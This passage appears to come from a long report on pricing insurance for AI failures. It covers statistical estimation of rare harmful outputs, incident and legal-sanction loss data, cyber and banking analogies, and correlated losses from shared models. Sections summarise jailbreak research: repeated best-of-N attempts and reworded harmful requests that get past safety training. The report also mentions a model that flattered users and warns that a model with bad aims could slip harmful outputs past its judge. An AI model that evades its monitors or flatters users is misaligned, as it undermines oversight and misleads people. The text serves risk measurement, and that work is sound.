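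That is the ideal case, because the altered model makes every harmful answer more common by the same factor. Now suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, and the alteration mainly affects one of them.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual kind | 0.00008 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| Harmful, unusual kind | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.4999 | 2 |

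About nine times out of ten, 1,000 samples from the altered model will include no answers of the unusual kind, and the estimate will be about 20% too low. When one such answer appears, it adds 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002, and the estimate is almost three times the true value. The method is right on average over many runs, but most runs underestimate the risk. If the altered model never gave the unusual kind of answer, no run would include it in the estimate.

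### Harmful answers from models that seem safe

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, applies importance sampling to five small models with downloadable weights. The researchers first measured the risk by brute force, using 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT and no tricks to get around the models' safety training. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

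| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single attempt, the model always chose the most likely next word, while in the 10,000 attempts it chose words with some randomness. So a model that refuses nearly every request on a single attempt may still answer most of them over many attempts.

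Angell and colleagues then built an altered version of each model that was less inclined to refuse. They tuned it to stay close to the original, because large differences make the importance weights erratic. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most when the behavior was rarest.

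The brute-force figures are themselves imprecise. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some of the importance sampling estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a small story-writing model, using 14,336 samples per run to estimate the probability of a toxic story. The reference value was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 80,000. Over 40 runs, the estimates averaged 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, not far above the reference value, but their standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so importance sampling did worse. Almost half of the altered model's stories were toxic, which suggests that a few stories with very large weights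 caused the spread.

Their own method samples only from the original model. It writes many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the behavior, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller share of the probability, so the total stays correct. On the toxic stories, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, which is a modest gain. The error in a single run could still be larger than the quantity being estimated.

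### From known requests to new ones

A single elicitation probability is a poor guide to how a model will respond to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. On a subset of 100 requests, this model gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

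They therefore forecast risk from the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. If F is the share of queries with a probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n.

For example, if 1% of the test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and found that the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

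This test was easier than a real deployment would be, because the split was random and most requests had rewordings in both groups. The formula also cannot extrapolate, since it gives a risk of zero for any threshold that no test query exceeded. The two methods could be combined, with importance sampling supplying the elicitation probabilities and the straight-line fit extending them to larger deployments.

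### When someone keeps trying

A determined user can send the same request many times and needs only one harmful answer. Safety researchers call this best-of-N sampling, although it doesn't use a reward model to select the answer, unlike the best-of-N methods described earlier. If each attempt produces a harmful answer with probability θ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N.

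The simplest way to predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 is to put each request's observed success rate into this formula. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts then gets a θ of zero, and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that θ varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes for each request. For large N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is then

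(share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how many requests have a θ near zero. Suppose that 20% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. The forecast is 8% after 1,000 attempts and 3% after 10,000.

The tests covered 159 harmful requests, three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. The beta model used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The judges' results often differed by more than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5% of requests had not succeeded after 1,000 attempts according to one judge, and 12% according to the other.

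Under a beta distribution, every request has some chance of succeeding. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution did not fit its data, because some requests succeeded almost every time and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. It added a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. If half of the 20% in the example belonged to such a group, at least 10% of requests would still be unsuccessful after 10,000 attempts, instead of 3%. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

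The power law in N is also in doubt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates do not follow a power law with a fixed exponent, and that results at large N depend on the few hardest prompts in a set of 400.

### Reaching still rarer events

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that physicists use to simulate unlikely events. The software starts with one completion of a prompt, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onward, and accepts or rejects each change. The acceptance rule favors texts that score high on some measure by a known factor, which the analysis removes at the end. The method needs only the completions, so outsiders could apply it to a model whose weights are private.

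*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* studies how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. According to its lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study completions that should occur only once in 100 trillion samples. With about 4 million ordinary samples, the rarest events one can expect to see have a probability of about 1 in 4 million.

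Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues regard them as correct only to within an order of magnitude. The results cover one model and a few prompts. The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the rare event, such as reading difficulty, to guide the search. A judge that gives almost every answer a zero doesn't provide such a score.

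Many of the most extreme texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the formula treated as a very long word. They were not sophisticated prose. A search for high scores will also find texts with misleadingly high scores, so someone has to read the results.

Kim and colleagues looked for rare failures among inputs instead of outputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school math problems by changing names and numbers. Failures concentrated on a few values. For one problem, 82% of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning which values cause failures and testing those more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer model calls than with uniform sampling. Failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy.

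The software has to find some failures before it can learn where failures are likely. Kim and colleagues excluded model-problem pairs with too few failures. The rates they measured were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" reliability allows. They also had a fixed list of values to vary, which real conversations don't provide.

Another approach proves a lower bound on the probability instead of estimating it. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total cannot exceed the true probability, however the search was done. The method can therefore prove that a model is more dangerous than a standard allows, but it cannot prove that a model is safe.

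| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound | Highest plausible failure rate | Test queries are independent and like real ones |
| Straight-line forecast | Highest elicitation probability among many queries | Scores have a tail index of zero |
| Importance sampling | Elicitation probability of one query | The altered model gives every kind of harmful answer often enough |
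| Beta model | Success after many attempts | Success rates follow a beta distribution |
| Accept-or-reject search | Probability of an extreme score | The score rises gradually toward the event |
| Learned inputs | Failure rate over a fixed set of inputs | Failures cluster, and a small sample finds some |

### Test queries unlike real use

These estimates all apply only to the queries or conversations that the evaluator chose. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* makes this explicit by computing Clopper–Pearson bounds for specified distributions of multi-turn conversations. For one distribution of conversations about cybercrime, the lower bound on DeepSeek-R1's rate of catastrophic answers was above 70%. That bound applies to someone who steers the conversation the way the researchers simulated, and is little evidence of how often ordinary users would get such answers.

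An unrepresentative test can also make a model look too safe. Suppose 1% of real queries are in a language the test left out. A million test queries without a failure then give no information about that 1%, which is 10 million queries a day if the model receives a billion. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries. They suggest building tests from past usage, but note that attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications for it. Updating the model can also make the estimates out of date.

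### Judge errors larger than the rate itself

False alarms distort tiny failure rates even more than they distort the share of top severity grades. If one answer in a million is harmful and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate is about 100 times too high.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. With 10,000 answers per request, the same judge would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. This could account for some of the large increases that Angell and colleagues found. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their judge raises fewer false alarms. Even if every answer it flagged for that model were a false alarm, spread evenly over the requests, the rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

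Importance sampling increases the error caused by a false alarm. In the earlier example, a harmless answer has a weight of 2, while a typical harmful answer has a weight of 0.00016. One harmless answer wrongly flagged among 1,000 adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability.

People can correct many of these mistakes by reading every flagged answer, or at least those with the largest weights. Missed failures are harder to correct because they are among millions of answers that nobody reads. If a judge recognizes only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound after a clean test is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable model with bad aims could produce harmful outputs that its judge does not recognize.

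### Behaviors nobody specified

The evaluator has to name a behavior before estimating its probability, so a test that finds no weapon instructions gives no assurance about fraud. Standards also change as people discover new kinds of harm. Liu and colleagues simulated such a change by lowering the toxicity threshold for failure from 5 to 3 after sampling. When they reused the old samples, the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic texts. Their own method was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the version.

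This is a good reason for developers to keep a large sample of outputs from the original model, which they can score again under a new definition. The sample would still have to contain the behavior that the new definition covers, and rescoring would not catch harm that a judge cannot recognize from the text, such as advice that is dangerous only for a particular patient.

### From probabilities to losses

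Suppose that a model receives a billion queries a day and that one in 100,000 concerns a dangerous subject. If the mean elicitation probability for those queries is 1 in 10,000, the model gives one harmful answer a day, or 365 a year. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to a loss, and those losses average $100 million, the expected loss is

365 × 0.0001 × $100 million = $3.65 million a year.

There would be no loss in about 96% of years. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average. If the elicitation probability were off by that much, the expected loss could be anywhere from $73,000 to $180 million.

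The calculation uses the *mean* elicitation probability over real queries, counting repeats, but many of the forecasts are for the maximum. The maximum matters when people share a query that works. If 1,000 people learned the worst query for model E and each used it once, the model would give about 500 harmful answers. Because these answers would all have the same cause, a Poisson model would understate the chance of a very bad month.

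A loss distribution also needs a range of severities instead of a single yes-or-no behavior. Researchers could get one with the same sampling methods by estimating the probability of exceeding each of several severity scores. Liu and colleagues come close with their toxicity thresholds. For one story prompt, the probability of a score of at least 3 was 2.9 in 10,000, and the probability of at least 5 was 0.44 in 10,000, which gives a severity slope of about 0.4 per point. This slope applies to one prompt and one small model, and converting it into a tail of losses would still require knowing how fast harm grows with the score.

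The chance that someone acts on a harmful answer, and the size of the loss if they do, depend on people's skills and intentions and on safeguards outside the model. To estimate either, an analyst needs records of what happened after real failures rather than more sampled answers.

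## Loss data from incidents and comparable risks

A severity distribution in dollars has to be based on actual losses, but few public records of AI failures include a dollar amount. Analysts therefore have to combine the available amounts with data from better-documented risks.

### AI incident collections

Researchers often use three public collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. People submit reports to the first two and reviewers check them, while the OECD gathers its entries automatically.

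Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the first two collections and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. For each one they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and the causes, but not the costs. They labeled 52 incidents as involving financial or earnings loss, but the label is the same for a loss of $500 or $5 million.

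The news reports behind such entries seldom include a cost, partly because they usually appear before anyone has calculated it. Settlements come later and are often confidential. The collections also exist mainly to sort incidents by kind. For example, the OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) classifies the sanctions as an incident because the harm has already happened.

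Not all of the 499 incidents were model failures. Malicious use contributed to 198, many involving deepfakes, and in those the model often did what its user wanted. Hallucination contributed to only 56. When a report did not establish whether anyone came to harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as wrong and very harmful. Assuming the worst is reasonable for a catalog of possible harms, but it would bias a severity distribution upward.

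### How selective reporting distorts both parts

Li and colleagues warn that sensational incidents such as deepfakes are probably overreported, while workers may hide unapproved use of AI. Harm that builds up slowly is mostly missing, because both collections define an incident as a single event.

System C, whose losses start at $100 and have a Pareto exponent of 1.5, is a simple example of how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of a loss becoming public rises with the square root of its size, from 1% for a $100 loss to 100% for a $1 million loss.

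| Per 100,000 failures | All losses | Public losses |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Median | $159 | $200 |
| Mean | $300 | $1,120 |
| Total | $30 million | $1.7 million |
| Pareto exponent, up to $1 million | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Someone who saw only the public losses would miss 98.5% of the failures, estimate the mean loss at almost four times its true value, and suspect that the mean was infinite. An insurer that took both frequency and severity from public reports would underestimate the total loss by a factor of 18. If it used its own measurement of the failure rate and took only severity from public reports, it would overestimate the total by a factor of 3.7.

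### Court sanctions for invented citations

Court decisions provide a public record, with amounts attached, of one kind of language model failure. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge may issue a fine or make the lawyer pay the other side's costs. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects these decisions from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the collection held 2,203 decisions in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

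Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database on October 12 and found 587 US entries involving a lawyer, of which 158 listed a monetary amount. Its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) is a selected list of 19 US cases, 12 of which list an amount. The second column of the table is based on the total penalties and fees listed for each of those 12 cases.

| | All US lawyer entries with an amount | Selected cases with an amount |
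|---|---|---|
| Number | 158 | 12 |
| Median | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Mean | Between $3,500 and $39,000 | $19,200 |
| Largest | $110,204 | $110,204 |

Vaquill does not give a mean for the 158 entries, and its other figures only narrow the mean to the range shown. Among the 12 selected cases, the largest, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, accounts for nearly half of the total. The median of the selected cases is three times that of the full set, presumably because large penalties make a case notable. The full set's median is consistent with the $1,500 to $5,000 that a New York judge called typical, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

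The tail is hard to estimate. Sixty-nine of the 158 amounts are $5,000 or more. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted six US sanctions above $50,000 in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. If we treat both counts as coming from the same population, which is only roughly true, amounts ten times as large are about 11 times rarer. That implies a Pareto exponent of about 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.4, so we can't tell whether the mean is finite.

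A more basic problem is that sanctions measure punishment rather than harm. The *Couvrette* total includes a $15,500 fine, which the court calculated at $500 per invented case and $1,000 per invented quotation. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) traces this formula to an earlier Oregon decision. The formula multiplies the number of failures by a fixed amount, so the fine doesn't reflect how much harm each failure did. The other $94,704 was for the opponents' legal fees, which are closer to a real loss. But the court also permanently dismissed the client's claims, and the total doesn't include their value.

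The lawyer's behavior afterward also affects the penalty. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that serious consequences were much rarer when lawyers promptly admitted the error. Seven of Vaquill's 19 selected cases involved no fine, but in one of those seven the lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, most of it on probation. An analyst who counted only fines would record that case as a zero loss and badly understate its severity.

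The number of cases doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written citations. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name was about 25% for early models, 1.2% for the best version from mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. The rise from 1.2% to 6.6% is about fivefold, while the number of cases rose 26-fold. Wider use, longer lists of citations and closer checking probably explain much of the difference.

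The sanctions data therefore support a rough estimate of what a US lawyer will pay once a judge finds an invented citation and imposes a penalty. They provide little information about the cost to clients and courts, and none about the losses a coding agent or medical chatbot might cause.

### Making the most of a few losses

Actuaries rarely rely on a small set of losses alone. If one customer has had only a few, they combine that customer's average with the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own data is its *credibility*, Z:

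estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × group average, where Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of losses, and k is the variance of individual losses for one customer divided by the variance of the true averages across customers. The customer's own record therefore counts for more when customers differ a lot and for less when individual losses vary a lot.

Suppose failures cost an insurer's customers $20,000 on average, but one customer has had ten failures that averaged $50,000. Individual losses have a standard deviation of $100,000, and the customers' true averages have a standard deviation of $20,000. Then k is 100,000²/20,000² = 25, Z is 10/(10 + 25) = 0.29, and the estimate for this customer is $28,600. If the average were still $50,000 after 100 failures, Z would be 0.8 and the estimate would be $44,000.

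This calculation fails when losses are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, which happens if the tail index ξ is 0.5 or more. Then k is infinite, and Z is zero no matter how many losses the customer has had. An insurer can avoid this by capping each loss at, say, $100,000 before applying the formula, and estimating the tail from pooled data.

A *Bayesian prior* expresses what an analyst believes before seeing the data, and how firmly. A common prior for failure rates gives the credibility formula. Suppose that similar agents have had two costly failures per 10,000 tasks, and that the analyst gives this rate as much weight as 50,000 observed tasks, which would include ten failures. If a new agent has two costly failures in its first 50,000 tasks, its estimated rate is (10 + 2)/100,000, or 1.2 per 10,000.

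A prior on a tail index can easily outweigh the data. In the earlier peaks-over-threshold example, a $50,000 threshold left about 22 losses, and the standard error of ξ was 0.32. Suppose those losses give an estimate of 0.5, and comparable risks suggest a prior centered on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 0.64, with 72% of the weight on the prior, so the choice of comparable risk matters more than the insurer's own losses.

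Experts can also construct scenarios, such as an agent that sends wrong payments for a whole weekend, and estimate how likely and costly each one is. Malavasi and colleagues note that Basel II required banks to use scenarios alongside data on their own and external losses, and information about their internal controls. Scenarios can cover events that have never happened, but the estimates depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) cites scenario studies of extreme cyberattacks, with estimated losses ranging from 0.2% to 2% of economic output.

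### Borrowing a distribution

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process until enough AI data exist. The main example is a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. One method draws from the distribution for older robots but, with a small probability, draws from a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution instead. The other method starts with the old distribution unchanged, refits it as data arrive, and switches to a heavier-tailed one if the fit is poor.

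Adding a heavy-tailed part at least makes the assumption about rare disasters visible, but that assumption then determines the answer. Suppose an AI system replaces clerks whose errors cost $300 on average and never come near $1 million. The analyst sets ε at 0.001 and the scale of the GPD at $10,000. One failure in 2.6 million then costs more than $1 million if ξ is 0.5, compared with one in 243,000 if ξ is 0.8.

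New data correct these choices slowly, because it takes about 3,000 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing one from the heavy-tailed part, and one is far too few to estimate ξ. The second method is riskier for large losses because it assumes, until the data show otherwise, that the AI system fails no worse than whatever it replaced.

### Cyber losses as the closest substitute

Cyber incidents also arise from software, and they have a much longer record of losses in dollars. Malavasi and colleagues used a commercial database of these incidents, compiled from news reports, regulators and other public sources. In every category, the mean loss is far above the median.

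| Type of incident, 2008–2020 | Losses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized contact or disclosure | 1,417 | $0.03 million | $3.6 million |
| Malicious data breach | 719 | $0.53 million | $24.9 million |
| IT configuration error | 57 | $0.82 million | $18.8 million |
| IT processing error | 39 | $2.6 million | $86.4 million |

They used the Hill estimator and found Pareto exponents typically below 0.5, which means ξ is above 2. They conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, regardless of industry or type of incident.

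The evidence for such an extreme tail is weaker than it looks. The mean loss from a malicious breach is 47 times the median. A lognormal distribution has a true ξ of zero, but in a large lognormal sample with the same mean-to-median ratio, the Hill estimator gives 1.3 for the largest tenth of losses and 2.2 for the largest half. Low thresholds could therefore account for estimates above 2. When Malavasi and colleagues later fitted GPDs, they kept nearly all the losses for most types of incident, including 619 of the 719 malicious breaches.

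Estimates also change with the selection of records and the method. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) used the same database but included incidents from as early as 1990. Its mean for IT configuration errors is $6.1 million instead of $18.8 million. The paper also tried estimators that exclude or down-weight the largest losses, because some of the huge reported amounts may never be paid. Depending on the approach, the calculated price of insurance ranged from affordable to prohibitive.

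Sorting incidents by type may not help much in forecasting their severity. In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) used five years of cyber losses at a time to forecast the next year's. Standard categories helped to forecast the number of incidents, but severity forecasts based on them were often no better than forecasts based on random categories or none. The tests had limited power to detect an improvement. Even so, an insurer with few AI losses would probably do better to estimate frequency separately for each type of failure and fit one severity distribution to all the losses.

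Henderson and colleagues argue that the sizes of cyber events that hit many companies at once follow a power law. An existing list contains only 24 such catastrophes in 30 years, too few for a reliable fit, so they had a language model search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with several victims. It found more than 150. Insurance payments don't reflect the full loss because of deductibles and limits, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. The four known catastrophes of the period all ranked in the top ten by this measure.

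A power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.52. Its exponent was 0.74, which means a ξ of about 1.35, and events ten times as large were 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal distribution fitted slightly better, though not significantly, so the power law is plausible but unproven. The power law describes numbers of victims, so if losses grow faster than the number of victims, their tail is even heavier.

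Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that a $200 billion event, 100 times the size they assume for the 2023 MOVEit breach, would occur once every 206 years on average, which they consider manageable for the insurance market. This figure is the mean of 10,000 resampled fits, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and a minority of fits with very long intervals raise it. Scaling their 4.2-year interval for a MOVEit-sized event by the best-fitting exponent gives about 130 years.

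The exponent also makes their conclusion less reassuring. With a ξ of 1.35, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the largest event.

### What the cyber analogy misses

Most entries in the cyber database involve an attack or a misuse of personal data. The categories closest to an AI model's mistakes are probably IT configuration and processing errors, which together have only 96 losses. Their mean losses are among the highest, but with so few cases, one or two very large losses could have raised the means.

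AI loss records are likely to be less complete than cyber records, which are already far from complete. Victims of a ransomware attack learn of it from the demand for payment, while a model can give slightly wrong answers for months before anyone checks. US law also requires companies to disclose many data breaches, but it does not require them to disclose ordinary wrong answers from a chatbot.

Cyber records mainly count what an incident cost the organization involved, but Li and colleagues found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Records of the user's own costs would therefore leave out much of the harm. Bad medical advice can also cause injury or death, and business losses from a data breach are a poor guide to those harms.

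### What happened when banks tried this

Banks have used separate frequency and severity models to estimate extreme losses, and their regulators eventually stopped accepting the results. Under Basel II, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed to cover operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000. As Peters and colleagues described in 2011, the standard scheme has seven event types and eight business lines, so a bank might have to fit a frequency distribution and a severity distribution for each of 56 combinations, but the rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data.

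Such an estimate can be unstable because it is sensitive to the GPD's ξ. Suppose a bank has recorded 100 losses above €1 million in ten years, and a GPD fitted to them has a scale of €1 million and a ξ of 0.8. The bank expects ten such losses a year, so the 99.9% annual figure is close to the size that one in 10,000 of them exceeds, or about €2 billion. If ξ is one standard error (0.18) lower or higher and the scale is unchanged, the figure becomes €0.5 billion or €8.5 billion.

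In March 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed abolishing the internal models. It argued that they were too complex and that banks' methods differed too much for their capital figures to be comparable, which had reduced confidence in the figures. The final rules of December 2017 replaced the models with a single formula based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its average losses over the past ten years. For a large bank with typical losses, doubling that average raises required capital by only 24%, and national regulators may leave out the adjustment.

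Peters, Shevchenko and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the proposed formula was itself unstable and responded poorly to a bank's actual risk. They also showed that it could require more capital from a merged bank than from its parts separately. They wanted the Committee to keep internal models and standardize how banks built them. Standardizing the models would have made the results easier to compare, but it could not have supplied the missing data on extreme losses.

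An insurer of AI agents would start with even less data than the banks had, but pricing a policy with a limit is easier than what the banks' models failed to do. Those models had to estimate the losses in a 1-in-1,000 year from only a few years of data, which is unusually hard. The insurer needs only the average payment below the limit. With the $1,000 deductible and $100,000 limit used earlier, it could estimate that average from 300 system C claims with a standard error of about 17%.

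## Shared causes and changing models

The 17% standard error holds only if the 300 claims arose independently, the system still fails as it did before, and future users resemble past ones. All three conditions are doubtful for language models.

### One defect, many losses

A defect in a widely used model can cause the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas a clerk who misreads a contract makes one mistake at one company. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a factory's vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

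Xu and colleagues represent this with a *common shock*. They write each customer's loss as

Y = (1 − Z) × (ordinary loss) + Z × (loss in a shared failure).

Z is 1 if a shared failure occurs, which has probability q, and 0 otherwise. It has the same value for every customer. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of the average loss approaches

q × (1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀)²,

where m₁ is the mean loss per customer in a shared failure and m₀ is the mean loss otherwise. Differences between individual customers average out, but the average itself still jumps from m₀ to m₁ when the shared failure occurs.

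Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers who all use the same model. In an ordinary year, each customer has a 1% chance of losing $100,000, so the expected loss per customer, m₀, is $1,000. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a shared fault, which raises each customer's chance of that loss to 50%, so m₁ is $50,000. The overall expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,490 per customer. The table compares these customers with customers who have the same expected loss but whose losses are independent.

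| Customers | Standard deviation of average loss, independent | Standard deviation of average loss, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,100 | $12,100 |
| 100 | $1,210 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $383 | $4,890 |
| 10,000 | $121 | $4,880 |

By this measure, the 1,000 customers spread the risk no better than six independent ones would, and adding more hardly helps.

A fault year costs the insurer about $50 million, or 34 years of expected losses. To survive one, the insurer needs about $48.5 million more than the expected-loss premiums bring in. If investors want a return of 8% a year on that money, that return costs $3,900 per customer, more than twice the expected loss. Ten years of claims have a 90% chance of not including a fault year. From such a record, the insurer would estimate an average loss of $1,000 and find no dependence between customers.

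Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for TVaR. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In the example, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is $50,000 per customer, compared with about $2,600 for 1,000 independent customers. They also consider agents that react to each other. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, both ordinary and shared losses double. If agents defer to each other more in a crisis, losses can rise together even when the agents don't share a model. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave open how large these effects are in practice.

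### Spreading customers across models

An insurer could try to restore independence by covering users of different models. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among four models with independent faults, a single fault would cost about $13 million instead of $50 million. At least one fault would occur in about 4% of years, and the standard deviation of the average loss would fall by half.

Such a split is hard to achieve in the current market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of what businesses spend on access to models, according to Trout and colleagues. Products from different vendors may also run on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers' own risk software, where using several vendors does not spread the risk of an error in a foundation model they share.

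Different models may also make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining behavior was correlated between models, more strongly for more capable ones. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. In a simulated market, false commentary that every agent read raised pricing errors to between five and seven times the baseline, so a shared source of information can act as a common shock.

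This is a reason to doubt that faults in the four models would be independent, but it doesn't show how often they would coincide. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Ross and colleagues also measured trades rather than losses, and they leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

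Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, which everyone notices, but much less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. However, providers can repair a shared defect for everyone at once. In 2025, OpenAI took about a week to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues reported that they had found no major loss from a universal vulnerability.

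### Limits, reinsurance and accumulation modeling

Xu and colleagues say that insurers must combine trace-based pricing with limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop. The effect of a limit depends on what it applies to. In the example, a limit of $25,000 per customer would reduce the fault-year bill from $50 million to $12.5 million and the ordinary bill from $1 million to $250,000, so a fault year would still cost 50 times as much as an ordinary one. A $10,000 limit that applied only to defects in the underlying model would leave ordinary cover unchanged and reduce the fault-year bill to $5 million, with customers bearing the other $45 million.

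For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding all losses caused by failures of the underlying model. They acknowledge that this is hard to enforce, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether an error came from the model or from how a customer set it up.

The contract must also define an event. In the earlier case of a chatbot that quotes wrong prices to 500 customers, suppose each quote costs $2,000 and the policy has a $1,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit per event. If each quote is an event, the insurer pays $500,000. If the defect behind the quotes is the event, it pays $100,000. Billions of dollars depended on a similar question after the attacks on the Twin Towers, which could be counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest settling such questions in the contract, for example by stating whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as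 a single loss.

*Reinsurance* is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer agreed to pay everything above $5 million a year, it would pay $45 million in a fault year, at an expected cost of $450,000 a year. It would charge the insurer for that expected cost and for the capital it has to hold. If its other contracts cover unrelated risks such as hurricanes, it can hold less capital against this risk than the insurer would. But if it covered ten such insurers whose customers all used the same model, it could owe $450 million in one year.

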